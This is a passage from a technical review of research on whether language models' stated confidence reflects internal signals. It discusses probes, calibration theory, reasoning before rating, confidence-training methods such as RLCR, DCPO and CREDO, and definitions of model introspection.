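Probes on newer models suggest that the signal may level off as models grow. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a correctness probe's AUROC rose from 0.80 in GPT-2 to 0.84 in GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.94 in Qwen2-7B to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B. The models read prepared text instead of writing their own answers, and the two Qwen models belong to different generations. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more features to use. Still, if a 7B model's signal is already this good, any large improvement in stated confidence beyond that size would have to come from the model reporting the signal better.

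### Why predicting text could produce a calibrated signal

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how a base model could become calibrated without being trained to know how often it is right. The paper measures confidence in an answer by how often the model gives it when sampled repeatedly, counting answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as one. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence in its most common answer matches how often that answer is right.

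Their explanation starts from what miscalibration would cost during pretraining, which minimises the average of $-\ln P(\text{text})$. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favourite meaning on a set of questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every wording of that meaning by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3. This would lower its confidence to 60% and change its average loss by

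$$-0.6\,\ln\tfrac{6}{7} - 0.4\,\ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx -0.023$$

Correcting this error lowers the loss, so a model that has finished training shouldn't still be making it if the correction was easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The correction is harder to make because the model writes one token at a time. Before it writes a first token such as "Paris" or "It's", it must estimate how likely its full answer is to mean Paris. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a model can easily estimate, from the question alone, how often its answers will have each meaning. The model doesn't need to know which meaning is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with this ability could represent the correction with a small addition to its computation.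 They assume that training finds the correction, which they consider plausible but don't prove.

This account implies that calibration may fail in three situations:

- **After reinforcement learning or preference training.** These methods reward something other than matching the probabilities of text.
- **When the model reasons in writing.** A model often can't predict its answer to a hard mathematics problem until it has worked through it.
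- **On questions unlike the training text.** TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, is an example.

Results from more than 650 experiments, on models from 0.5B to 72B parameters, mostly matched the first two predictions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, a version trained on example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version that then had preference training did not.

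Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in too few of the samples. Small add-ons were also trained to predict Qwen2.5 models' own answers from the question. The models whose answers were easy to predict tended to be better calibrated.

Size had no clear effect on the base models' calibration. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and the researchers, who used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, found it unrelated to calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues found their gains in calibration on multiple-choice questions, so the gains may not extend to open-ended answers.

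A larger model's signal could still be more informative without being better calibrated. If a signal is perfectly calibrated, its covariance with correctness equals its own variance, so

$$\text{corr}(S, C) = \frac{\text{sd}(S)}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy. Take two perfectly calibrated models that are each right half the time. If one model's confidence has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the other's has one of 0.35, their signals correlate with correctness at 0.4 and 0.7. The second model separates what it knows from what it doesn't more sharply, and a comparison of calibration errors would miss this.

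Nakkiran and colleagues leave stated confidence out of their study. Their argument gives reason to think that a model uses its expected answers when choosing the words of an answer, but not when someone asks for a percentage afterwards. The theory can therefore explain why a signal exists, but not why a larger model would report it better.

### Evidence on the readout

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a readout that improves with model size, although its models gave a verdict, "supported" or "unsupported", instead of stating a confidence. The output margin in the table is the model's relative preference for one verdict over the other before it outputs either.

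| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUROC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of the verdict | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |

The smallest model's activations separated the two kinds of case almost perfectly, and its output margin separated them fairly well, but its verdicts were no better than guessing. The margin was off-centre, so the model favoured one verdict even when the margin ranked the cases correctly. Across 90 prompt configurations of five models, accuracy fell steadily as the margin moved further off-centre, and a large enough shift reduced any model's accuracy to chance. In the larger models, the margin was roughly centred.

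This readout was also sensitive to the prompt's format. When the prompt assigned arbitrary letters to the verdicts, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Stating a confidence is also harder than giving a verdict, because the model has to place its signal on a whole scale.

In the food-photograph study, Ferdous compared token probability with stated confidence in two sizes of the Qwen2-VL model. The AUROCs are averages over 19 conditions: the clean set of 100 photographs and 18 degraded versions of that set.

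| | 2B, full precision | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a usable number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gap | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Ferdous compares the two compressed models and concludes that the gap between what a model knows and what it states widens with size. But the simple model predicts a wider gap when the signal improves and the readout stays the same. AUROCs aren't correlations, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but their distance from 0.5 allows a rough comparison. For the compressed 2B model, the AUROC is 0.11 above chance for stated confidence and 0.30 above chance for token probability, a ratio of 37%. The ratio for the 7B model is 40%, so on these figures the readout hardly changed.

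Compression complicates this conclusion. It cut the 2B model's token-probability AUROC from 0.95 to 0.80, so much of the rise to 0.98 may be due to the larger model being less affected by compression. Compared with the 2B model at full precision, the 7B model has only a slightly better signal, but the gap is narrower and the ratio rises from 13% to 40%, which would suggest a better readout. Without a 7B model at full precision, the study can't separate these possibilities.

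The study also covers only two model sizes from one family, and the 7B model averaged six or seven errors per 100 images, so each condition's AUROC depends on very few wrong answers. The compressed 2B model's stated confidence is available only for replies that contained a number. The most reliable finding is that the 7B model's stated confidence, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.56 in all three low-light conditions, was much less useful than its token probability.

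*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) attributes similarly uninformative ratings in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters to "a readout failure" rather than a lack of capacity. If so, extra parameters alone may not fix the problem. Steering has a weaker effect in Qwen 2.5 7B than in Gemma 3 27B, which may mean that the larger model has a stronger readout, but the models differ in family as well as size.

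### Reasoning before rating

A model can also report its confidence better by thinking in writing before it gives a number. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure.

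Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart on one set of factual questions (57% compared with 64%), but its AUROC was higher (0.721 compared with 0.643). The count of 33 may need correcting, because the published scores for Qwen3 with reasoning switched on are identical to those for another model, QwQ, throughout the main results, which suggests a copying error. The duplication also affects the study's only comparison between two modes of a single model.

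Other experiments in the study tested the effect of the written reasoning more directly. GPT-4.1 edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which then gave its answer and confidence again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning that the model received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
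| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the part about confidence, which didn't require GPT-4.1 to edit the text, made little difference. Removing the alternatives the model had considered did more damage, although accuracy stayed the same. A person who read only the arguments for an answer would become more confident too. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but improved its AUROC, so the useful information wasn't in those phrases.

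Reasoning also helped models without special training for it. GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 when the prompt included three examples of long reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues found a simpler version of this effect in 2022. Showing a model five of its own sampled answers improved its P(True) estimates on short-answer tasks.

Reasoning may produce these gains by helping the model read an internal signal it already had, or by producing evidence that anyone could use. For example, if a model writes that a hare's nest might be a burrow, then writes that rabbits dig burrows and hares don't, a reader can see why its confidence in the answer "form" should rise.

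Podolak and Verma (2025) argue for the second source in *Read Your Own Mind*. They tested the same R1 model on 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before answering. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, however, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed.

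Podolak and Verma then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the reasoning and predict the R1 model's answer. If several answers seemed likely, they counted this as uncertainty. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 of the R1 model's own stated confidence. They conclude that the model has no directly accessible uncertainty and has to create it by exploring possible answers in text.

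The experiment shows that the text contains useful evidence, but the conclusion is too strong. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to include the correct answer in its list of candidates, so when the R1 model was wrong, the list could contain a rival answer that was missing when the model was right. This may have inflated the reader's score. The reader's uncertainty and the R1 model's stated confidence were about equally useful, but they differed, with a rank correlation of only 0.57. A model with an internal signal of doubt may also write down more alternatives because of it, in which case the text reflects a signal that already existed.

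The R1 model's stated confidence was still somewhat informative without reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.66 on Podolak and Verma's factual questions and 0.689 on TriviaQA in Yoon and colleagues' study. Gemma's stated confidence depended on an internal signal even though its prompt allowed no reasoning. How much reasoning helps probably depends on the task, since in the forecasting study the models' confidence was mostly fixed before they started to reason.

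Larger models may report their confidence better because they reason more usefully. Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning improved calibration more in larger models. They attribute the improvement to the quality of the reasoning rather than its length, because forcing the models to reason for longer didn't reliably help.

The simple model leaves out the effect of any reasoning the language model writes before stating its confidence. This text may improve the internal signal, because the language model processes what it has written, or it may affect the stated number directly. The formula holds only if $S$ is the signal after the reasoning and includes everything in the text that influences the report.

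### Imitating calibrated speakers

Larger models predict text better, so they may simply be better at imitating how people express confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) claims that stated confidence in general is this kind of imitation, because models have learned how people talk about being sure but not how often those people are right. The paper asserts this as part of a broader argument and doesn't test it.

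Imitation could improve discrimination as well as style. People tend to hedge about obscure dates and speak firmly about capital cities. Obscure dates are also harder for language models, so a model that copied this habit would state higher confidence in its right answers without using any signal of its own. A larger model could copy the habit more precisely. The correlation between its stated confidence and correctness would then come from the question and would exceed what the formula allows.

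Ferdous similarly suggests that stated confidence is a surface behaviour that becomes more fluent but not more truthful as models get larger. The evidence for greater fluency is that the share of usable replies rose from 64% to 100%. But the 2B model already gave a usable number 99% of the time at full precision, so this gain mostly reflects damage from compression.

The Gemma experiments are hard to reconcile with a version of the hypothesis in which stated confidence depends only on the text, because swapping activations changed Gemma's stated confidence while the question and answer stayed the same. The two 12B models are weaker evidence against this version. A habit copied from people should not depend on which questions each model could answer, but the result for these models concerns a trained output rather than a stated number.

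Imitation and readout can also occur together. Training on human text may teach a model to sound sure when it has a strong internal signal and unsure when it has a weak one. The model would then have learned the behaviour by imitation, but would produce it by reading out the signal. Kadavath and colleagues point out that their tests can't distinguish the truth from what people say. A model trained on human text might only learn to sound sure wherever people do, in which case it would pass many of the same tests but fail on widespread misconceptions.

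### Results that would count against each explanation

The explanations make different predictions for models from one family that learned from the same data and are equally accurate on the test questions.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Larger models have a better signal | Stated confidence improves with size, but the signal that drives it predicts correctness no better |
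| Larger models have a better readout | The correlation between stated confidence and that signal doesn't rise with size |
| Larger models gain more from reasoning | Their advantage is just as large when they have to answer and rate immediately |
| The gain from reasoning comes only from evidence in the text | The model's ratings beat those of an equally capable model that reads the same reasoning |
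| Larger models only imitate people better | Changing the internal signal, with the text held fixed, changes the stated confidence as much in larger models as in smaller ones |

To test either the signal or the readout, researchers need to identify the signal through interventions, as in Gemma, not just by picking the probe that best predicts correctness. If such a probe became more accurate with model size but the model didn't use what the probe detects, the readout would seem to get worse even though the model still reported its confidence the same way.

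## Training models to state what they internally represent

Training can also improve a model's stated confidence without making the model larger. Miao and Ungar used steering to set the number from outside, whereas a trained model should produce a better number unaided. Most training methods compare the number with whether the answer was right. A model trained this way can improve its calibration either by reporting an internal signal it already has or by learning from scratch which questions it tends to get wrong.

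### The first demonstration

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task that they built. They kept GPT-3's answers fixed and trained only its stated confidence, using questions that mostly involved addition and subtraction. The label for each answer was GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type. For example, if GPT-3 got 19% of one type right, every answer of that type was labeled 19%, even the correct ones.

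They then tested the model on two kinds of question absent from its training: Multiply-divide questions, which used new operations and were harder, and Multi-answer questions, which had several right answers (such as any prime number below 208) and were easier. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on the Multi-answer tasks and 21% on the training tasks, so a calibrated model had to state higher confidence than was usual in training. The table gives Brier scores.

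| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, stated number | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Trained model, stated word | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |
| Regression on surface features | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Probe on GPT-3 embeddings | 0.312 | 0.140 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model's stated confidence wasn't simply a copy of its token probabilities, because the two measures did well on different questions and their errors correlated only moderately across the Multiply-divide tasks. But Multi-answer questions are a poor test of token probability. A model asked to name a prime splits its probability among all the primes it could name, even if it is certain that its answer is prime. On Multiply-divide, where each question had one right answer, token probability was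 more accurate than the trained model's stated number, so the number left out useful information.

The regression's surface features were the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did clearly worse than the trained model on Multiply-divide, but nearly as well as the model's confidence stated in words on Multi-answer. The regression also could not have learned that multiplication is harder than addition, because none of its training questions involved multiplication, whereas GPT-3 could have learned this from ordinary text. The comparison therefore rules out the simplest cues, but not a general sense of which arithmetic questions are hard.

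Two other results suggest that GPT-3 already had information useful for calibration before finetuning. With 50 examples in the prompt and no finetuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the finetuned model. The finetuned model also did very slightly better when the researchers replaced confidence words such as "low" and "high" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", so its performance didn't depend on the usual meanings of those words.

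Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would be a more principled way to train confidence than fixed labels. Other researchers have since used it on models that reason before answering and found that some of the improvement carries over to new subjects.

### Why a scoring rule rewards honest numbers

Suppose a model believes its answer has a probability $p$ of being right and states $q$. Under the Brier score it loses $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so its expected loss is

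$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. The expected loss is therefore smallest when the model's stated confidence matches its belief. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. If $p$ is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

Training with a proper scoring rule compares a model's stated confidence with real outcomes, not with its internal confidence. It therefore trains the model to state its success rate, which matches its internal confidence only if that confidence is itself calibrated. The training rewards calibration, and reporting internal confidence is at most a way to achieve it.

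Developers often train reasoning models with a simpler reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then $p$, the probability that the answer is right, whatever confidence the model states. This gives the model no incentive to express doubt or to decline a question, since a guess with a 10% chance of success gets 0.1 on average and "I don't know" gets 0. Reward models that score confident replies higher actively push stated confidence up.

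### Rewarding the number along with the answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the reward for correctness. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their method, RLCR, uses

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A model can't increase this reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, even though it would then be perfectly calibrated. A model that states $q = p$ expects to earn $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule prevents deliberate errors. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

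The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then its confidence as a number. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A wrong answer gets a reward of −0.81 if the stated confidence is 90% and −0.04 if it is 20%, so the model learns to state the lower confidence in such cases.

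The training questions came from HotpotQA and required facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The last two columns of the table give averages over six other datasets.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
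| Trained for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| *Other measures for the correctness-only model:* | | | | | |
| Token probability | | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe, final layer | | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model as judge | | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The correctness-only model had an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what a model would get by stating 100% every time. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from lowering the model's overall stated confidence. Always stating 62% would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to distinguish some of its wrong answers from right ones, although it may have done this partly by noticing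 when a paragraph was missing.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the number

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration causes a conflict. When a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers, a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, while a step that improves calibration lowers it. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' result, which describes the best possible model rather than the path training takes towards it. The conflict may be milder than Ma, Wen and colleagues suggest, because their argument treats accuracy as fixed when working out the calibration step, and higher accuracy also reduces overconfidence.

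The DCPO method rewards the solution text only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. Because a single outcome is 0 or 1 and largely a matter of luck, DCPO also changes the confidence target, combining that outcome with the share of correct answers among all replies sampled for the question. On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128.

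Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, retrained the same model with both DCPO and RLCR. DCPO was again more accurate in mathematics (72.2% compared with 68.2%), but this time it was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.217 compared with 0.159. This may be partly because DCPO, as Fan and colleagues describe it, penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. If the target gives equal weight to the outcome and the group's success rate, it is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average penalty is then lower for stating 0.8 (0.20) than for stating the model's true success rate of 0.6 (0.24).

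### A readout in place of a written number

Fan and colleagues argue that writing the confidence as text is itself a problem. Sampling the number adds noise, and in practice models use only a few values. Training can also only reward or penalise the number after the model has written it, rather than adjust it directly.

Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high and one for low confidence. After the answer and a written analysis of its uncertainty, the model reaches a position where it must choose between them. If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the scores of the two tokens before the softmax, the confidence is

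$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

Because $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can directly reduce the squared distance between $c$ and a target. When training the model's answers, CREDO also gives more weight to replies whose outcome differed from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

The table shows results in mathematics for three sizes of Qwen3, with AUROC first and ECE second. The "averaged digits" row uses the average of the numbers the untrained model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the number it wrote.

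| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, written number | 0.691 / 0.531 | 0.641 / 0.468 | 0.640 / 0.474 |
| Untrained, averaged digits | 0.717 / 0.557 | 0.765 / 0.446 | 0.772 / 0.443 |
| Trained for correctness only | 0.782 / 0.391 | 0.813 / 0.221 | 0.820 / 0.174 |
| RLCR | 0.853 / 0.145 | 0.836 / 0.186 | 0.837 / 0.167 |
| DCPO | 0.823 / 0.203 | 0.797 / 0.220 | 0.846 / 0.222 |
| CREDO | 0.905 / 0.115 | 0.884 / 0.116 | 0.933 / 0.094 |

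CREDO did best on both measures at every size and also had the highest accuracy. Fan and colleagues say its calibration advantage grows with model size. Its lead in ECE over the next best method rose from 0.03 at 1.7B to 0.07 at 4B and 8B, but the trend is uncertain because they trained each method only once at the two smaller sizes.

As the untrained models increased in size from 1.7B to 8B, the AUROC of the written number fell slightly, while that of the averaged digits rose. The larger models' probabilities contained more information about which answers were right, but the numbers they wrote didn't reflect it. Accuracy also rose, from 27% to 44%, so the comparison doesn't hold accuracy constant.

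With CREDO, the text contains only a token for high or low confidence and the number comes from the model's probabilities, so it isn't a stated confidence in the usual sense. Like DCPO, CREDO mixes the outcome with the group's success rate. This pulls the confidence towards the model's average on that question, so it isn't quite the model's best estimate for each answer. With Fan and colleagues' settings, an answer with a 90% chance of being right, on a question the model gets right half the time, has an ideal readout of about 73%.

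### Labels and distillation

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used supervised finetuning to train models on confidence labels alone, with no examples of self-checking. The models began to write longer, self-checking answers when their confidence was low and shorter answers when it was high. Calibration and accuracy improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two other sets of reasoning problems. The longer answers could simply mean that hard problems take longer to solve. The self-checking is more surprising, and according to the paper, it appeared in nearly all the cases where a model corrected its answer.

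*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tries to predict correctness before a model answers, using information learned from its activations afterwards. It first trains a probe to predict correctness from activations after the answer. It then trains a second predictor to reproduce the probe's output from activations before the answer. The table gives average AUROCs for five open models.

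| | Ordinary probe before answering | Distilled predictor before answering | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The distilled predictor beat an ordinary probe even when both had only 25 training examples. That comparison is biased toward distillation, because the probe that supplied the distilled predictor's targets had learned from the full training set. The method also leaves the model's own report unchanged, so someone would still have to train the model to state the predictor's output.

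### An existing signal or a new predictor

These gains do not show what the model learned. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* that a pretrained model already has a weak confidence signal, and that training mainly sharpens a late step that turns the signal into a number. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, using a reward algebraically equivalent to RLCR's. Its average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%, close to its accuracy of 36%. Its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, well below the 0.230 it would have scored by stating 36% for every answer, so its stated confidence after training helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

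The reported expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 with training. The first figure can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which was 0.52 before training. The improvement was probably larger than reported.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the final unembedding to activations from earlier layers to see which token the model would favour there. Before training, the model ended up favouring high confidence numbers after both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted the confidence to low numbers for many of the wrong answers. Training also changed the model's probabilities much more at the confidence digit than at a typical word of the reasoning.

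They then compared the activations of the trained and untrained models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of activations arrange the same examples in the same way. CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. The measure can detect change, since it fell steadily in the late layers when the researchers trained another copy of the model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. Both kinds of training changed the weights by a similar amount.

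This is good evidence that the model didn't need to rebuild its representations to state better numbers, but weaker evidence that it is reporting an existing confidence signal. CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most, so it could stay near 1 even if training added a new signal along a minor direction. The late step could also be using something other than confidence. Before this training, the model already represents the topic of a question, and training could teach it to write low numbers for topics on which it often fails. That late change would build a new predictor of errors from existing features, and the logit lens and CKA results could look the same.

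### Three tests

Probing the model before and after confidence training would help separate these possibilities. If the model learns to report an existing signal, a correctness probe on the model before confidence training should already do about as well as the trained model's stated number. The results so far are mixed. In Fan and colleagues' study, a small classifier attached to an 8B model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.902 in mathematics, compared with 0.820 for that model's stated number and 0.933 for CREDO. So most of the information was available without any confidence training. Damani and colleagues' linear probe reached only 0.55, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, but it used only the final layer, and the model hadn't written an analysis of its uncertainty.

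A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so an intervention would be a stronger test. Researchers could find the confidence signal in the original model, as Kumaran and colleagues did in Gemma, and steer it by the same amount before and after training. If training improves the readout, the stated confidence should follow the signal more closely afterwards.

A second test is to try the model on a new subject, where it should do badly if it has only learned which kinds of training question it fails on. On other datasets, RLCR's AUROC barely changed (0.69 to 0.68) but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, so the ranking of answers transferred much better than the confidence levels. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, an RLCR model trained on code had an AUROC of 0.815 in mathematics, close to the 0.831 of a model trained on mathematics. The distilled predictors, however, transferred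 to new datasets in the same subject but did much worse across subjects.

Good transfer between tasks is consistent with stated confidence being a readout of internal state, but a general sense of which questions are hard would also transfer. Poor transfer doesn't rule out a readout, because a real signal may differ between tasks, as Gemma's verdict signal seems to.

A third test is to train a second model on the first one's record of right and wrong answers. If the second model predicts the first one's errors as well as the first does, the first may have needed only such a record. Damani and colleagues included a version of this control, listed in the table as the second model. It read the correctness-only model's question, reasoning and answer, and learned to predict whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.66, close to RLCR's 0.69, so on familiar questions a separate model could learn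 most of the information in the RLCR model's stated confidence. On the other datasets, the second model's AUROC fell to 0.58, while RLCR's was 0.68.

That gap is the best sign here that the RLCR model learned more than a record of errors, but there are other explanations. The judge and the RLCR model rated answers from different models, and the judge could not reason in writing before giving a number. Damani and colleagues suggest that written reasoning about uncertainty, the changing targets of reinforcement learning, or shared internal representations could account for the better transfer. Only shared representations would involve a signal the model has about itself. The judge also started from the same base model as the RLCR model, so it may have had similar knowledge and similar blind spots. A better control would use a different model of equal ability, let it reason for as long as the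 RLCR model, and have both rate the same answers.

### Whether training changes the signal

Training a model's stated confidence could change the internal signal as well as how the model reports it. The same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the confidence, and the training isn't confined to the last few layers. In CREDO, the calibration loss acts on every layer that contributes to the two token scores.

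Jang and colleagues trained only the number, but the models' written reasoning changed too, which suggests that such changes do spread. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the changes seem to have stayed closer to the number, so how far they spread may depend on the method. A change of this kind might be an improvement, because a model that learns to check its work has better evidence about its answer, and its internal signal should become more accurate. But agreement between the number and a probe fitted after training would then not show that the model had the signal before training.

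To find out, researchers could run the trained and untrained models on the same fixed texts, which removes the effect of different reasoning. They would apply the probe fitted to the untrained model to both models, and fit a new probe to the trained model.

| Old probe on the trained model | New probe on the trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as before | No better than the old probe | The signal is unchanged, and any improvement is in the readout |
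| As accurate as before | More accurate than the old probe | Training added information |
| Less accurate | As accurate as the old probe was before | The information moved to a different direction |
| Less accurate | Less accurate than the old probe was before | Training weakened the signal |

Fitting only a new probe wouldn't show that a signal had moved, and using only the old one could make a moved signal look lost. Guo and colleagues' comparison doesn't distinguish these cases, because a high CKA doesn't show how well the activations predict correctness. The distinction also matters when someone uses a probe to check whether a model's stated confidence is honest. If training on the report also changes what the probe measures, the probe can agree with the stated confidence without being an independent check on it.

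## Whether stated confidence is introspection

Introspection ordinarily means learning about one's own mind directly instead of by observing one's own behaviour. A model that says it is 90% sure seems to do this, and the experiments on Gemma show that a signal inside the model helps determine the number. Whether that makes the number an introspective report depends on which of several proposed definitions of introspection one uses.

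### Three standards

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the most permissive definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The causal requirement rules out imitation. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do. They conclude that the description was most likely copied from what human writers say about their work, and so was not introspection.

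Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, and the person says "I have a fever". The report is accurate and has the right cause, but anyone in the room could have made it. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. The report doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, but the process behind it must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

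Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this requirement and add that the report must come from a second-order computation, one that uses a representation about another of the model's representations. A model that labels a film review as positive reads this off its hidden states, but nobody would say that it introspects on them. The paper compares the distinction to one in programming, where ordinary programs use the values in memory, while reflective programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

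Accurate reports can't show that a computation is second-order, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows too large could be accurate without representing the activation as one of its own states. Singh and colleagues want experiments in which first-order and second-order accounts predict different results, along with evidence about how the model is organised internally. They acknowledge that some philosophers ask for less, including those who think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others.

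### Guessing the sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan accept one case as a minimal example of introspection. They told Gemini that it had a sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, and asked whether it was high or low. In one run at a low temperature, Gemini described its recent responses as consistent and accurate, and correctly concluded that the temperature was low.

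The sampling temperature acts only after the network has computed its scores, so the activations behind the model's first word don't reflect it. But the temperature affects which words appear, and those words become part of the input for the next ones. The temperature can therefore influence the model's report through the text, which is all that Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires. Anyone else who reads the text can infer the temperature in the same way.

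Song and colleagues tested whether models judge their own temperature from the style of their text. They had two GPT and two Gemini models write a sentence at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2 and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and sometimes specified that it should be factual or crazy. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. A model can therefore answer correctly by relying on the style of its text, and a change in the instructions can make its answer wrong.

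They then compared three ways of judging the temperature behind a sentence:

- **Self-reflection.** The model writes a sentence and then judges its own temperature.
- **Within-model prediction.** The same model, in a new run, sees the prompt and the sentence and judges the temperature of whichever model wrote it.
- **Across-model prediction.** A different model does the same.

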